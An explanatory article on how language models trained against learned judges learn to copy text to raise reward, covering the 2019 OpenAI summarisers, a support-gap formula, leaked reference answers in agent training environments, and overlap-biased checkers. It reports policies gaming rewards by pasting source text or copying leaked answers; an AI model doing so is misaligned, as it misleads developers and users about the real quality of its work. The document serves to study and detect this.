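# How language models learn to copy text to win reward from learned judges

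## Learned rewards and the kinds of copying that exploit them

Reinforcement learning against a learned judge trains a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers. The judge, which is any learned model whose output serves as the reward, scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this method when no simple program can check whether an answer is good, as with summaries, advice or long replies to open questions. The judge is the method's weak point. If it gives high scores to text copied from elsewhere, the policy can earn reward by copying, whether or not that helps readers.

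Suppose a resident asks an assistant why the Mill Lane footbridge is closed and when it will open again. The assistant has a council notice that reads: "The Mill Lane footbridge closed on 3 March after inspectors found corrosion in two of its main cables. Repairs will take eleven weeks from that date. The bridge first opened in 1934." To answer well, the assistant must give the reason and work out that the bridge should reopen around 19 May. But it could score well in several ways without doing that.

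### The training loop

Training repeats the same four steps, often hundreds or thousands of times.

1. The policy reads a prompt and writes one or more answers. Chance plays a part in the choice of each token, so two answers to the same prompt usually differ.
2. The judge reads each answer and returns a number, the reward.
3. The training algorithm turns the reward into an advantage, a positive or negative weight for how much better or worse the answer did than some baseline.
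4. An update changes the policy's parameters. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely in that context, and tokens with a negative one less likely.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) drew eight answers to each of 32 mathematics problems at each of 300 steps, so the judge scored 76,800 answers in a single run. Paying people to read them all would be slow and expensive, which is the main reason to use a learned judge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early demonstration of the method at OpenAI, trained each policy on two million sampled texts but used only 60,000 human judgements for each summarisation model.

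In this loop, the policy writes an answer and receives a score, and the update makes that answer more or less likely next time. The policy never sees a better answer than its own. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* that the reinforcement-learning stage uses only the prompts from the training data and discards the answers that came with them.

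### Three kinds of judge

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, describe the usual recipe. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and training adjusts the reward model until the preferred answers tend to score higher. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability: with no gap the odds are even, with a gap of 1 the higher-scoring answer should win about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3 about 95%. The comparisons record which answer people liked. They don't record why, so the reward model has to pick up the reasons from whatever the preferred answers have in common. (Another language model can supply the preferences in place of people, in which case its tastes go into the reward model instead.)

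A support checker has the narrower job of estimating the probability that a source text supports a given sentence. Developers use it to train systems for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step fetches passages and the policy writes its answer from them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) counts a sentence as supported when the checker's estimate is at least one half, and its faithfulness reward is the share of an answer's sentences that pass. An answer with eight sentences, six of them supported, earns 0.75. The checker is given only the sentence and the passages, so the score doesn't depend on whether the sentence answers the question. "The bridge first opened in 1934" can pass if a passage supports it, even when the question is about something else.

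The third kind is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade. The instructions can be loose. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) prints a prompt that asks for a whole number from 1 to 10, based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and how well the answer keeps to the user's constraints. The instructions can also include a reference answer for comparison, as with the judges that Lyu and colleagues used, or a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the judge scores each criterion separately and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the reward is the share of criteria that the answer passes. A rubric for the footbridge question might have three criteria, one for the cause, one for the reopening date and one for a civil tone. An answer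 that politely explained the corrosion but left out the May reopening would pass two of the three.

Rewards can also come from ordinary programs, such as a set of tests that code must pass. Models exploit these too, and some of the best-documented cases of copying involve them, but a program's mistakes have different causes from a learned judge's.

### From scores to updates

Most of the relevant training runs use one of two algorithms, which differ mainly in the baseline they compare a reward against.

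Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which dates from 2017, usually compares an answer's reward with a prediction from an extra network that developers train alongside the policy. The advantage reflects how far the reward is above or below that prediction. PPO also limits how much one batch of answers can change the policy. Once a token's probability has moved beyond a set ratio of its earlier value, the algorithm stops pushing it further in that direction.

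Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in DeepSeekMath (2024), drops the forecast and compares answers with each other. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers to the footbridge question receive rewards of 1.0, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.18, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. In the standard version, every token of an answer gets that answer's advantage, whether it belongs to a weak sentence or a good one. If all the answers in a group receive the same reward, the judge's score provides no training signal. At one checkpoint in *OPD Before RL*, all eight answers got full rubric credit in 41.2% of the groups.

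Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* that a better algorithm wouldn't solve the problem of a faulty judge. The algorithm makes high-scoring text more likely, so if some of that text is bad, a more effective algorithm still makes it more likely.

Many developers add a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). It charges the policy for moving away from the model it started as. In the version that Ziegler and colleagues used, the training reward for an answer is

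judge's score − β × log(probability of the answer under the policy ÷ its probability under the starting model)

where β sets the price. If training has made an answer 20 times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.05 the answer loses 0.15. The penalty keeps the policy's writing varied, and it holds the policy near the sort of text on which the judge's scores mean something, since a reward model that learned from the starting model's answers has no experience of very different ones. Some runs do without it, including those of Lyu and colleagues. The charge depends only on the change from the starting model. It contains no term for copying, so if the starting model already pasted a good deal, pasting at the same rate stays cheap.

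### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without the improvement it was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains it with two quantities. The true reward is how good an answer is to the people who want it, which nobody can observe directly during training. The proxy reward is the number that training uses instead. The two tend to rise together early in training. Under strong optimization pressure, the policy moves towards kinds of text that were rare in the judge's training data, where the proxy reward can rise without the true reward.

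Writers disagree slightly about what counts as reward hacking. Wang and colleagues use a strict definition from earlier theoretical work, which requires the true reward to fall. Pang and colleagues, who prefer the name "reward gaming", describe a common usage in which it is enough for the true reward to stay flat while the proxy rises. The looser definition suits copying better, because an answer that the policy has pasted together may be no worse than what it wrote before training, even though the rising score suggests it has improved.

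An experiment from the same paper shows that a generator can exploit even a small flaw in a judge's training data. Pang and colleagues trained a judge to recognise valid Sudoku grids from a million examples, including 500 invalid grids that they had deliberately labelled "valid". Those 500 grids all ended in the digit 7, and no other example did. The judge scored 99.3% on held-out examples. They then trained a small generator against it. The reward rose above 0.8 and about 85% of the generated grids ended in 7, but the share of valid grids stayed below 15% throughout training.

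None of this requires the policy to intend anything. The term also covers different kinds of events. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible test cases, tampering with the test environment, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. It warns against combining them into one rate. The same warning applies to copying, because "the model copied" can describe events with different causes.

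### Where the copied text comes from

The simplest text for a policy to copy is the prompt itself. A policy asked about the footbridge might write: "You would like to know why the Mill Lane footbridge is closed and when it will open again. The closure of the Mill Lane footbridge has a reason, and it will open again in due course." A judge that scores relevance may give this answer some credit because every phrase is on topic, even though it tells the resident nothing new.

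Supplied documents usually appear in the same prompt as the question but, unlike the question, they contain facts that the user may not have. Here the policy copies the whole council notice, including the mention of 1934, and leaves the resident to add eleven weeks to 3 March. A support checker would pass all three copied sentences. The evidence that training against a learned judge produces copying is strongest for this kind, which Pham and colleagues study.

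A reference answer that only the judge should see can also leak to the policy. For example, a bug might attach the reference "Corroded cables; reopens about 19 May" to the search results that the policy receives. The policy can then repeat it and get full marks. The judge may be working correctly, because the answer does match the reference. The fault is in the task, and whoever built it needs to fix the leak. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training teams of AI agents, found some form of the reference, sometimes the rubric, leaking to the model in 60 training environments, mostly through feedback messages, stray data attached to tool results, and error texts. The models in *Maco-RL* (2026) copied working code that the builders had left in the task's folders. Many of the graders in these two projects were programs, so the cases show that policies will copy an answer they can reach, but they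 are weak evidence about which answers learned judges favor.

The last source is the model's memory of its training text, which it can sometimes reproduce nearly word for word. Suppose the resident asks for an original verse to mark the reopening of the bridge, and the policy writes out a stanza from a nineteenth-century poem. The judge isn't given the poem and may rate the stanza as accomplished verse. This kind of copying is much harder to establish because the prompt contains no document to compare with. A match with the training text may also not come from memory. Pappu and colleagues give examples in which the expected text resembles the prompt so closely that a model could produce it by copying the prompt. They therefore count a passage as memorised only if a model trained on it reproduces it and a comparison model not trained on it does not. There is far less evidence that judges drive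 copying from memory than that they drive copying from supplied documents, and results about one don't carry over to the other.

### When copying is an exploit

Copying is an exploit when the judge rewards it but the user wanted something else. If the resident had asked exactly what the notice says about the repairs, pasting the sentence would be the right answer, and the judge should reward it. Pham and colleagues likewise say that an ordinary faithfulness reward already produces verbatim quotation in applications that call for it. They also cite a method that deliberately trains models to copy more so that they make up less. Copying out of habit, with no reward for it, may be a defect but isn't reward hacking.

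The same copied sentence can be a quotation in one answer and an exploit in another, and it's impossible to tell which from the words alone. Some cases are hard to classify even when the request is known. For example, the human labellers for the 2019 summarisers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying.

It helps to sort an answer's sentences before arguing about the answer as a whole. An example is this reply to the resident: "The Mill Lane footbridge closed on 3 March after inspectors found corrosion in two of its main cables. You should be able to cross again from about 19 May. The bridge is closed at the moment."

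The opening sentence is copied, because it matches the notice word for word. Pham and colleagues call a sentence "copied" when at least half of its words fall within word-for-word matches of five or more words. Any other sentence is "authored", like the one about 19 May, which the policy had to work out. These labels describe only wording, so an authored sentence can still be false or closely paraphrase the notice.

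"The bridge is closed at the moment" is also authored, and it is true, but the resident said so in the question. Pham and colleagues call such a sentence vacuous. They test for this by running the support checker again with the question in place of the documents. If the sentence still passes, it needed no evidence. Their example is "The song was released", in reply to a question about a song.

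## A worked case: the summarisers that learned to copy in 2019

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write summaries that people would like, and the resulting model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. On most texts, the labellers who judged these summaries preferred them to summaries written by humans. The team described the failure in unusual detail, including the instructions they gave the labellers and how often the labellers agreed with each other, so readers can check the team's explanations against its own figures.

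### How the team trained the summarisers

The team started from GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model trained to predict text from web pages. They had it summarise news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset and Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read"). Each article is paired with the "highlights" that the news site published alongside it, and each post with a summary by its author. These human-written texts are the reference summaries. The main reinforcement-learning runs used the articles and posts but not the reference summaries.

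The model received up to 500 tokens of a text, followed by the cue "TL;DR:", and wrote a summary of up to 75 tokens. Labellers working through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, then read the text with four candidate summaries and picked the best one. Under their short instructions, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that the text didn't contain. For news articles, any quotation that didn't appear word for word in the article was also a fault. The authors also gave the labellers about 100 example comparisons to learn from.

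The reward model learned to predict these choices. Its formula extends the Bradley–Terry model from two candidates to four:

probability that labellers pick a summary = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all four summaries

A summary that scores 1 against three that score 0 should therefore win about 48% of the time. The policy was trained against this reward model using PPO and a KL penalty whose coefficient, β, was 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit.

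As the policy changed, the team kept sending its latest summaries to the labellers to keep the reward model's training data current. They retrained the reward model 19 times during the run, each time on all the labels they had so far, up to 60,000. This method, called online data collection, should make reward hacking harder, because labellers see each new trick and can mark it down. But it can't help when the labellers like the trick, because every new batch of labels then trains the reward model to reward it again.

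The team also tested the starting model without further training, a "supervised" model trained to imitate the reference summaries, and that supervised model after the same reinforcement learning. The simplest system was lead-3, a rule that copies the first three sentences of the text. For each pair of systems, three labellers compared summaries of 1,024 texts from each collection, and the majority's choice won.

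### What the policy wrote

This summariser copied from the source even though it lacked the special copying component that some earlier summarisers had. The table gives the results for TL;DR first and CNN/Daily Mail second. Each copying figure is 100 minus the corresponding figure in the table of new sentences in OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

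| System | Sentences copied whole | Accurate summaries, out of 30 | How often labellers preferred the main policy to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.7% / 8.3% | 6 / 6 | 96% / 91% |
| Supervised model | 3.1% / 16.4% | 8 / 19 | 97% / 80% |
| Supervised model, then reinforcement learning | 6.0% / 30.4% | 11 / 20 | 80% / 74% |
| Main policy (reinforcement learning only) | 71.0% / 97.5% | 26 / 29 | – |
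| Human reference summaries | 1.1% / 3.3% | not rated | 96% / 84% |
| First three sentences (lead-3) | all, by design | not rated | 45% / 40% |

A sentence counts as copied here only if all of it appears in the source, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. This test is stricter than Pham and colleagues' half-the-words rule, so some of the "new" sentences in the table may be copies with a word or two changed.

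Labellers preferred the main policy to the human summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but they preferred lead-3 to the main policy on 55% and 60% respectively. The trained policy therefore did slightly worse with its own labellers than a rule that can be written in one line of code. The exact margins shouldn't carry much weight. On Reddit posts, labellers also preferred a policy trained with 30,000 labels to the one trained with 60,000, by 60% to 40%, which suggests that results can vary by about ten points between training runs. The safest conclusion is that the policy was no better than lead-3.

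The accuracy column also needs some care, because the authors did the rating themselves and rated only 30 texts from each collection. They counted a summary as accurate if the source supported everything in it. In their prose, they give the main policy's accuracy as 90% and 95%, loosely rounded from 26 and 29 out of 30. Still, the gaps between 8 and 26 on Reddit posts and between 19 and 29 on news are too wide to put down to chance.

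A summary that is accurate in this sense can still leave out the main point. One sample article is about Google's launch of a phone service called Project Fi. The policy copied a sentence about Google already being a big provider of phone software and another about the new service switching between Wi-Fi and cellular networks. Both are true, but the summary omits the service's name and price, which the human reference includes.

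Copying can even make a true sentence misleading. In one Reddit post, the writer argues that nobody yet knows what went wrong with some voting machines. To show how the counts might differ harmlessly, the writer makes up an example, beginning with "E.g.", in which a machine shows 120 votes and officials report 100. The policy copied the example but dropped the "E.g.", so someone who read only the summary would think this had happened.

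Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the policy is compared with. Its summaries were true far more often than the starting model's, so the run is hard to call hacking under the strict definition, which requires true quality to fall. But the team wanted a model that could summarise in its own words, and the labellers' high marks made it seem that the model had learned to do this well.

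### Did the reward model know what was relevant?

The authors call their models "smart copiers" because the policy didn't always copy from the start of the text. To test this behaviour, they looked at texts with an uninformative opening, or preamble. For Reddit, these were posts that began with "hi", "hello", "hey", "ok", "okay" or "so". For news, they were articles with a colon among the first three words, as in "Winner: Simon Wood took home the TV crown". They then counted how often a summary opened with the same three words as the text.

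The policy did this 77.6% of the time across all news articles, but only 1.4% of the time on the 297 articles with a preamble. On Reddit, the rate fell from 28.3% to 0.2%. The reward model seems to have learned to distinguish useful sentences from useless ones.

But the starting model skipped preambles as well. Its copying rate fell from 10.4% to 1.0% on news and from 1.3% to zero on Reddit, before any labeller had judged anything. On the 297 news articles, the starting model and the trained policy differ by about one article (three against four). A reward model that rewarded copying regardless of relevance could produce the same result. The policy would copy more but keep avoiding the openings that GPT-2 already avoided, because the best policy under a KL penalty is the starting model's distribution over texts, reweighted by reward. Ziegler and colleagues also conclude that they can't show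 the reward model is smart about anything beyond copying.

A more direct test would skip the policy and compare the reward model's scores for two passages copied from the same article, one with the main news and one with a side detail. Because both passages are copied, copying could not explain a difference in their scores.

### Copying as the easiest way to be accurate

The paper offers two explanations for the copying, and both could be true. The first is that copying was the easiest way to avoid mistakes. The starting model sometimes copied, and its copied sentences were accurate. Since the labellers' instructions didn't penalise copying, those sentences won comparisons. The reward model learned to score them highly, and training made them more common.

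GPT-2 was bad at paraphrasing. The supervised model reworded nearly everything on Reddit and got only 8 of 30 summaries right, often because it swapped people's names or ran separate sentences together in ways that made no sense. Reinforcement learning on top of the supervised model barely helped. The number of accurate summaries rose from 8 to 11 on Reddit and from 19 to 20 on news, which could easily be luck. In these runs, copying was the only reliable way for a model this weak to be accurate.

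On news articles, the model that copied more at the start of training copied less at the end. The supervised model began by copying 16% of its sentences, twice as many as plain GPT-2, and finished at 30%, while plain GPT-2 finished at 98%. This doesn't fit well with the idea that training simply amplifies whatever copying the starting model already does. The paper doesn't explain the result. Perhaps the supervised model had learned the style of the news highlights so thoroughly that the KL penalty strongly discouraged long copied passages, but none of the runs tested this.

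Accuracy also doesn't explain why labellers preferred the copied text to the human summaries. According to OpenAI's post, the authors found the human summaries accurate and better at getting the overall message across. If so, labellers who cared only about accuracy should have split about evenly between the two, but the actual split was far from even.

### Copying as something labellers can check quickly

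The authors' other explanation is that copied summaries are quicker for labellers to check. To decide whether a reworded summary is accurate, a labeller has to read the text properly and think about it, but spotting a matching sentence takes seconds. A labeller in a hurry could follow what OpenAI calls the heuristic of "if the summary copies, then select it" and would rarely pick anything false.

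This does account for the lopsided preferences. Both lead-3 and the main policy copy heavily, the references hardly copy at all, and labellers chose lead-3 over the references on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. The extra instruction for news may have encouraged the habit, since a labeller who has to check that quotations are word for word is already scanning for matching text. (Copying was heavier on news, but the two datasets differ in so many other ways that this proves little.)

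The agreement figures offer weaker support. The appendix to Ziegler and colleagues reports how often two people picked the same Reddit summary out of four, where guessing would give 25%. Two authors agreed 61% of the time and two labellers 46%, but an author and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time. This pattern would appear if the labellers shared a rule that the authors didn't follow. It didn't appear on a separate task, in which labellers picked the most cheerful continuation of a story. There, labellers agreed with the authors slightly more often than with each other. However, the margins of error are about five points, and the paper's main text contradicts the appendix by giving 46% as the agreement between authors and labellers. The summaries in this check also came from the starting model, which seldom copied.

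The system for catching careless labellers had a related weakness. Scale mixed test questions with known answers into the work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. The summaries in those questions came from the starting model too. As the policy changed, the test questions looked less like the rest of the work, so doing well on them was weak evidence of how well a labeller judged the copied summaries. Labels also had to come back quickly, typically within about 30 minutes according to OpenAI, so some of a poor labeller's answers could reach the reward model before anyone noticed a problem.

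The evidence for this shortcut is indirect, because the paper infers it from labellers' choices and presents no timings or interviews to confirm it. Labellers could also have had reasons unrelated to the shortcut for rejecting some of the references. One Reddit user's summary of a long post about a musician reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The policy's summaries had to be at least 55 tokens long, so they would almost inevitably cover more than that.

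A later comparison suggests that the labellers had some reason to prefer lead-3 to the reference summaries of news articles. For a follow-up paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an overlapping team at OpenAI trained its labellers much more closely. These labellers still preferred lead-3 to the references, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale, though much of the gap came from lead-3 being longer. The researchers then looked at the 20 comparisons, out of 143, in which lead-3 had won by three points or more. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that the article didn't. The researchers concluded that the labellers had judged reasonably.

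On Reddit posts, by contrast, simple copying rules did poorly with the newer labellers. The posts differed slightly, because the team kept only those with references of 24 to 48 tokens, which would have excluded a seven-word joke. Even so, hurried checking is still a good explanation for the 2019 preferences on Reddit, though it may not be needed to explain those on news. This kind of copying can also arise without hurried people, since Pham and colleagues found it in policies trained against a support checker.

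### Signs that something was wrong

Ziegler and colleagues write that they failed to detect and penalise the labellers' shortcut because quality control is difficult when labels arrive continuously. Several warning signs were easy to check for, and one could be seen before any reinforcement learning.

- Labellers preferred the first three sentences to the human summaries. This comparison needs no trained policy, only a batch of labels. A result of 97% to 3% on Reddit posts would have told the team in advance that a reward model trained on these people's choices was likely to favor copying.
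- The share of copied sentences rose from 4% to 71% on Reddit and from 8% to 98% on news, while people writing references copied 1% and 3%. A short program can count this at every checkpoint without any labels.
- The policy beat the human summaries by a margin that was hard to believe for a model of its size. The authors themselves call this result "more worrisome".
- At the end of training, the policy still couldn't beat lead-3.
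- A separate measure disagreed with the labellers. ROUGE scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with the reference. Labellers preferred the policy to the supervised model on 80% of news articles, but its average ROUGE score was lower, at 28.7 against 31.1.
- The authors read the samples and disagreed with the labellers about which summaries were better.

ROUGE wouldn't have been enough to reveal the copying, because it doesn't penalise it. Lead-3, which simply copies an article's first three sentences, scored 31.6 on news, higher than the supervised model. An accuracy check would have been reassuring, since accuracy rose as the policy copied more. The labellers' verdict on the finished policy would have been reassuring too, because the team used the same pool of labellers, with the same instructions, for training and for the final evaluation. The team called this "perilous"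 in its paper. Such an evaluation can show that the policy learned what the labellers reward, but a shortcut that fools them during training will fool them again.

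## Why judges score copied text highly

The 2019 labellers may have chosen copied summaries because copying is quick to check. Learned judges also favor copied text, but saving time can't explain this, because they use as much computation on a copied sentence as on a reworded one. They can favor copied text for two reasons, which need different fixes.

A judge may correctly apply a criterion that is incomplete. A support checker is right to accept a sentence pasted from the council notice, because the notice does support it. But the developers also wanted the assistant to work out when the footbridge would reopen, and the checker's criterion doesn't cover that.

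The judge may instead be wrong because it treats shared words as a sign of support. Suppose another notice reads, "The inspector who warned the council closed the bridge." The answer "The council closed the bridge" repeats five consecutive words of the notice, so it counts as fully copied under Pham and colleagues' rule, but it is false because the inspector closed the bridge. A judge that relies on word overlap will accept it. A better judge would reject it but still accept the sentence pasted whole from the council notice.

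### The support gap

Pham and colleagues capture the effect of the incomplete criterion in a few lines of algebra. Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. The support checker accepts a share s_c of the copied sentences and a share s_a of the authored ones. The faithfulness reward, R, is the number of accepted sentences divided by n:

R = (n_c × s_c + n_a × s_a) ÷ n

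Now write ρ for the share of sentences that are copied, n_c ÷ n. The authored share is 1 − ρ, so

R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

If the two support rates stay fixed, the reward rises linearly with the fraction of sentences copied, from s_a when the policy writes everything itself to s_c when it copies everything. The slope, s_c − s_a, is the support gap. In an eight-sentence answer, replacing one authored sentence with a copied one raises the reward by an eighth of the gap, although the policy's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

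Human labels give a sense of the size. RAGTruth is a collection of answers that language models wrote from supplied passages, in which people marked the unsupported parts. Across 131,087 sentences, 12.2% of the authored ones contained an error, against 1.9% of the copied ones. That makes s_a 0.878 and s_c 0.981, a gap of about 0.10. With no copying the expected reward is 0.878. With half the sentences copied it is about 0.93, and with all of them copied it is 0.981. No learned checker had a hand in these labels, so a checker's mistakes can't have produced the gap. (People can also wave matching text through, as the 2019 labellers may have done, so the human figures aren't beyond suspicion.)

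A sentence counts as copied if at least half its words match the source, so a copied sentence can still be false. If a policy wrote that inspectors found corrosion in two of the footbridge's main "towers", 17 of the sentence's 18 words would match the notice, but the sentence would be false. Errors become rarer as the match gets closer, falling from 13.7% of sentences in the least-copied tenth of RAGTruth to 0.6% in the most-copied tenth.

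The same pattern appears in scores from the support checker used as the reward. Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from four language models on four question sets, before any training on the reward. The table averages their figures over the models.

| Question set | Authored sentences unsupported | Copied sentences unsupported | Ratio | Support gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClapNQ | 6.5% | 2.0% | 3.3 | 4.5 points |
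| RAGTruth | 10.0% | 4.3% | 2.3 | 5.7 points |
| ASQA | 19.5% | 5.8% | 3.4 | 13.7 points |
| ELI5 | 26.8% | 6.0% | 4.4 | 20.8 points |

On average, the checker rejected authored sentences 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones. For individual models, the ratio ranged from 1.8 to 8.1. Two other checkers that were not used in the reward also rejected authored sentences more often, one for every model and question set and the other in 15 of 16 cases.

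The reward depends on the difference rather than the ratio. ClapNQ and ASQA have nearly the same ratio, but a copied sentence earns three times as much extra reward on ASQA because the models make more mistakes there. The reward favours copying most on ELI5, where copying helps the reader least because a good answer has to be written rather than assembled from the passages.

The formula is exact for a single answer with its own support rates. Using it as a forecast assumes that a policy replaces typical sentences, and a policy that replaced only the sentences least likely to be supported would gain more. The averages could also arise because models copy when a question is easy and write their own text when it is hard. Pham and colleagues controlled for this by comparing answers to the same question. For every model and question set, the answers that copied more scored higher. Picking the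 highest-scoring of the eight answers also raised the share of copied text every time.

### An older warning from summarisation

*FEQA* (2020) reported that summarization models made factual errors more often as they reworded more. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, then asked whether published methods for making summaries more faithful did anything beyond making them copy more.

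They used Gigaword, a dataset in which a model writes a news headline from an article's opening sentence. They sorted the training examples into four groups by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that also appear in the source. They then trained a separate model on each group, without any method for improving accuracy, and had three people rate each model's output on 200 articles. Coverage rose from 50% for the model trained on the least extractive group to 87% for the model trained on the most extractive, and the share of output that raters judged faithful rose from 72% to 89%. The four models serve as a control because a useful method should produce more faithful summaries than a model that copies just as much.

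Neither of the two published methods tested on Gigaword was more faithful than the control models would be at the same coverage. Loss Truncation, which drops training examples that the model fits badly, scored 87.2% for faithfulness at 79.6% coverage. A straight line between the nearest control models gives about 87.8% at that coverage. The other method, which trains only on words that an automatic checker considers factual, scored 86.3% at 78.2% coverage, compared with about 87.5% for the controls by the same estimate.

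Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the methods' gains came mainly from extra copying. The Gigaword figures support a narrower claim, that neither method beat plain copying. An ordinary model trained on all the data scored 83.3% for faithfulness at a coverage of 76.1%. Based on the control line, the extra copying in Loss Truncation should have added less than one point, but the method gained nearly four. With only 200 articles, some of that gain could be luck. Anyone who reports a gain in faithfulness should also report how much the model copied.

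The same study shows that reworded outputs can also be faithful. For each article, the team used the human ratings to pick the most faithful of the four models' outputs, taking the most reworded one when several tied. Faithfulness rose to 98%, while coverage was only 64%. The models could reword accurately but didn't do so reliably, and an incomplete criterion doesn't reward accurate rewording more than pasted text.

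### When a judge mistakes overlap for support

A judge that counted shared words and a judge that understood every sentence would both score copied text highly, so those scores can't show that a judge is mistaking word overlap for support. The evidence has to come from text with high overlap and low support, or the reverse, where the two judges' scores would differ. The sentence about the inspector and the council is an example.

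Many support checkers are entailment models, which predict whether a sentence must be true if a given text is true. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found in 2019 that entailment models tend to accept sentences whose words overlap with the text, and Pham and colleagues cite this finding to help explain the support gap.

*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) looked for the same tendency in two checkers of that period. FactCC had learned from examples that its developers made by editing sentences from source articles, and DAE from human labels on individual words and the grammatical links between them. The test data were news summaries that 16 systems had written and people had already scored for faithfulness.

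Scores from FactCC and DAE correlated more strongly with density, a simple measure of the average length of the passages a summary copies, than with the human scores. FactCC's correlation was 0.59 with density and 0.36 with the human scores, while DAE's was 0.76 and 0.38. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation. Density alone tracked the human scores about as well as DAE did, and better than FactCC did.

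Copied text is more likely to be faithful, so these correlations alone don't prove the checkers are at fault. The team therefore gave them a harder test, measuring how often each measure picked the more faithful of two systems, first for all pairs and then only for pairs of systems that people had rated highly and that copied relatively little.

| Measure | Correct, all pairs | Correct, faithful systems that copy little |
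|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| New checker, trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

Among systems that copied similar amounts, both checkers did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. This group contains only some of the 16 systems, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop of about 40 points is hard to dismiss.

The last row is the best evidence that density was causing the errors. Durmus and colleagues trained the new checker so that its internal representation of a summary would not reveal how much the summary had copied. Its accuracy on the difficult pairs rose to 59%. FactCC rebuilt on the same underlying model but without that training reached only 28%, so a stronger starting model doesn't account for the improvement.

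The pattern also appeared outside summaries. In a test on chatbot replies that drew on Wikipedia text, a checker's scores correlated more strongly with density (0.51) than with people's judgements of whether the text supported the reply (0.37).

FactCC and DAE are small models from 2020 and 2021, so their error rates are weak evidence of how a checker that a developer would use today performs. Researchers still look for the problem. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024), for example, reports how its metrics correlate with density, coverage and length.

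### What current judges do

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the checker that Pham and colleagues used as their reward, makes many mistakes. Against human labels on RAGTruth, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported sentences) is 0.75, while guessing would score 0.5. This score doesn't show whether the mistakes favor copied text.

One result suggests that judges might score text higher simply because it resembles its source. Pham and colleagues took 21,970 sentences that counted as authored and were not vacuous, and divided them into three groups by their similarity to the nearest sentence in the passages. The checker accepted 74.8% of the least similar group, 86.2% of the middle group and 91.4% of the most similar. Acceptance therefore rose with similarity even among sentences below the threshold for copying. But sentences close to a source may also be true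 more often, as the human labels on RAGTruth suggest, so the higher acceptance could be due to either similarity itself or accuracy.

A judge can also widen the support gap by being too strict with new wording. "You should be able to cross again from about 19 May" follows from the council notice, but a checker can confirm this only if it can add eleven weeks to 3 March. A checker that can't will reject a correct sentence, and the policy will learn to avoid arithmetic.

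To separate the explanations, a developer could take sentences that people have marked as unsupported and test whether the checker wrongly accepts more of those with high overlap. The same test on supported sentences would show whether it wrongly rejects more of the reworded ones.

Pham and colleagues ran a more direct test, using two general-purpose language models as judges of whole answers. They made 404 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair had the same content, but one was a sentence copied word for word from a passage and the other was in a model's own words. A judge with no preference about wording would choose the copied answer half the time. Gemma-4-31B chose it in 47.2% of pairs, and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B in 62.9%.

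With 404 pairs, chance can move such a figure by about five points in either direction. Gemma's result is therefore consistent with no preference, while Mistral's isn't. Both models were told that quoting was neither a merit nor a fault, but this didn't remove Mistral's preference. The comparison slightly favors Gemma, because the team tried three sets of instructions and kept the one under which Gemma came closest to an even split. But Gemma also chose the copied form less than half the time under the other two, at 44.8% and 45.9%.

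So not every current judge prefers copied wording, but a developer can't assume that a particular judge is free of this bias. A few hundred pairs like these are enough to detect a bias as large as Mistral's before training starts.

Researchers can study how a judge's flaws affect a policy by adding the flaws deliberately. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added a bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, and tracked the score and the bonus separately. The features were particular words, blessings, self-praise and a set format. They did not include copying, but a bonus for verbatim text would fit the same design and would separate the effect of overlap errors from that of an incomplete criterion.

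### How a judge picks up a bad habit

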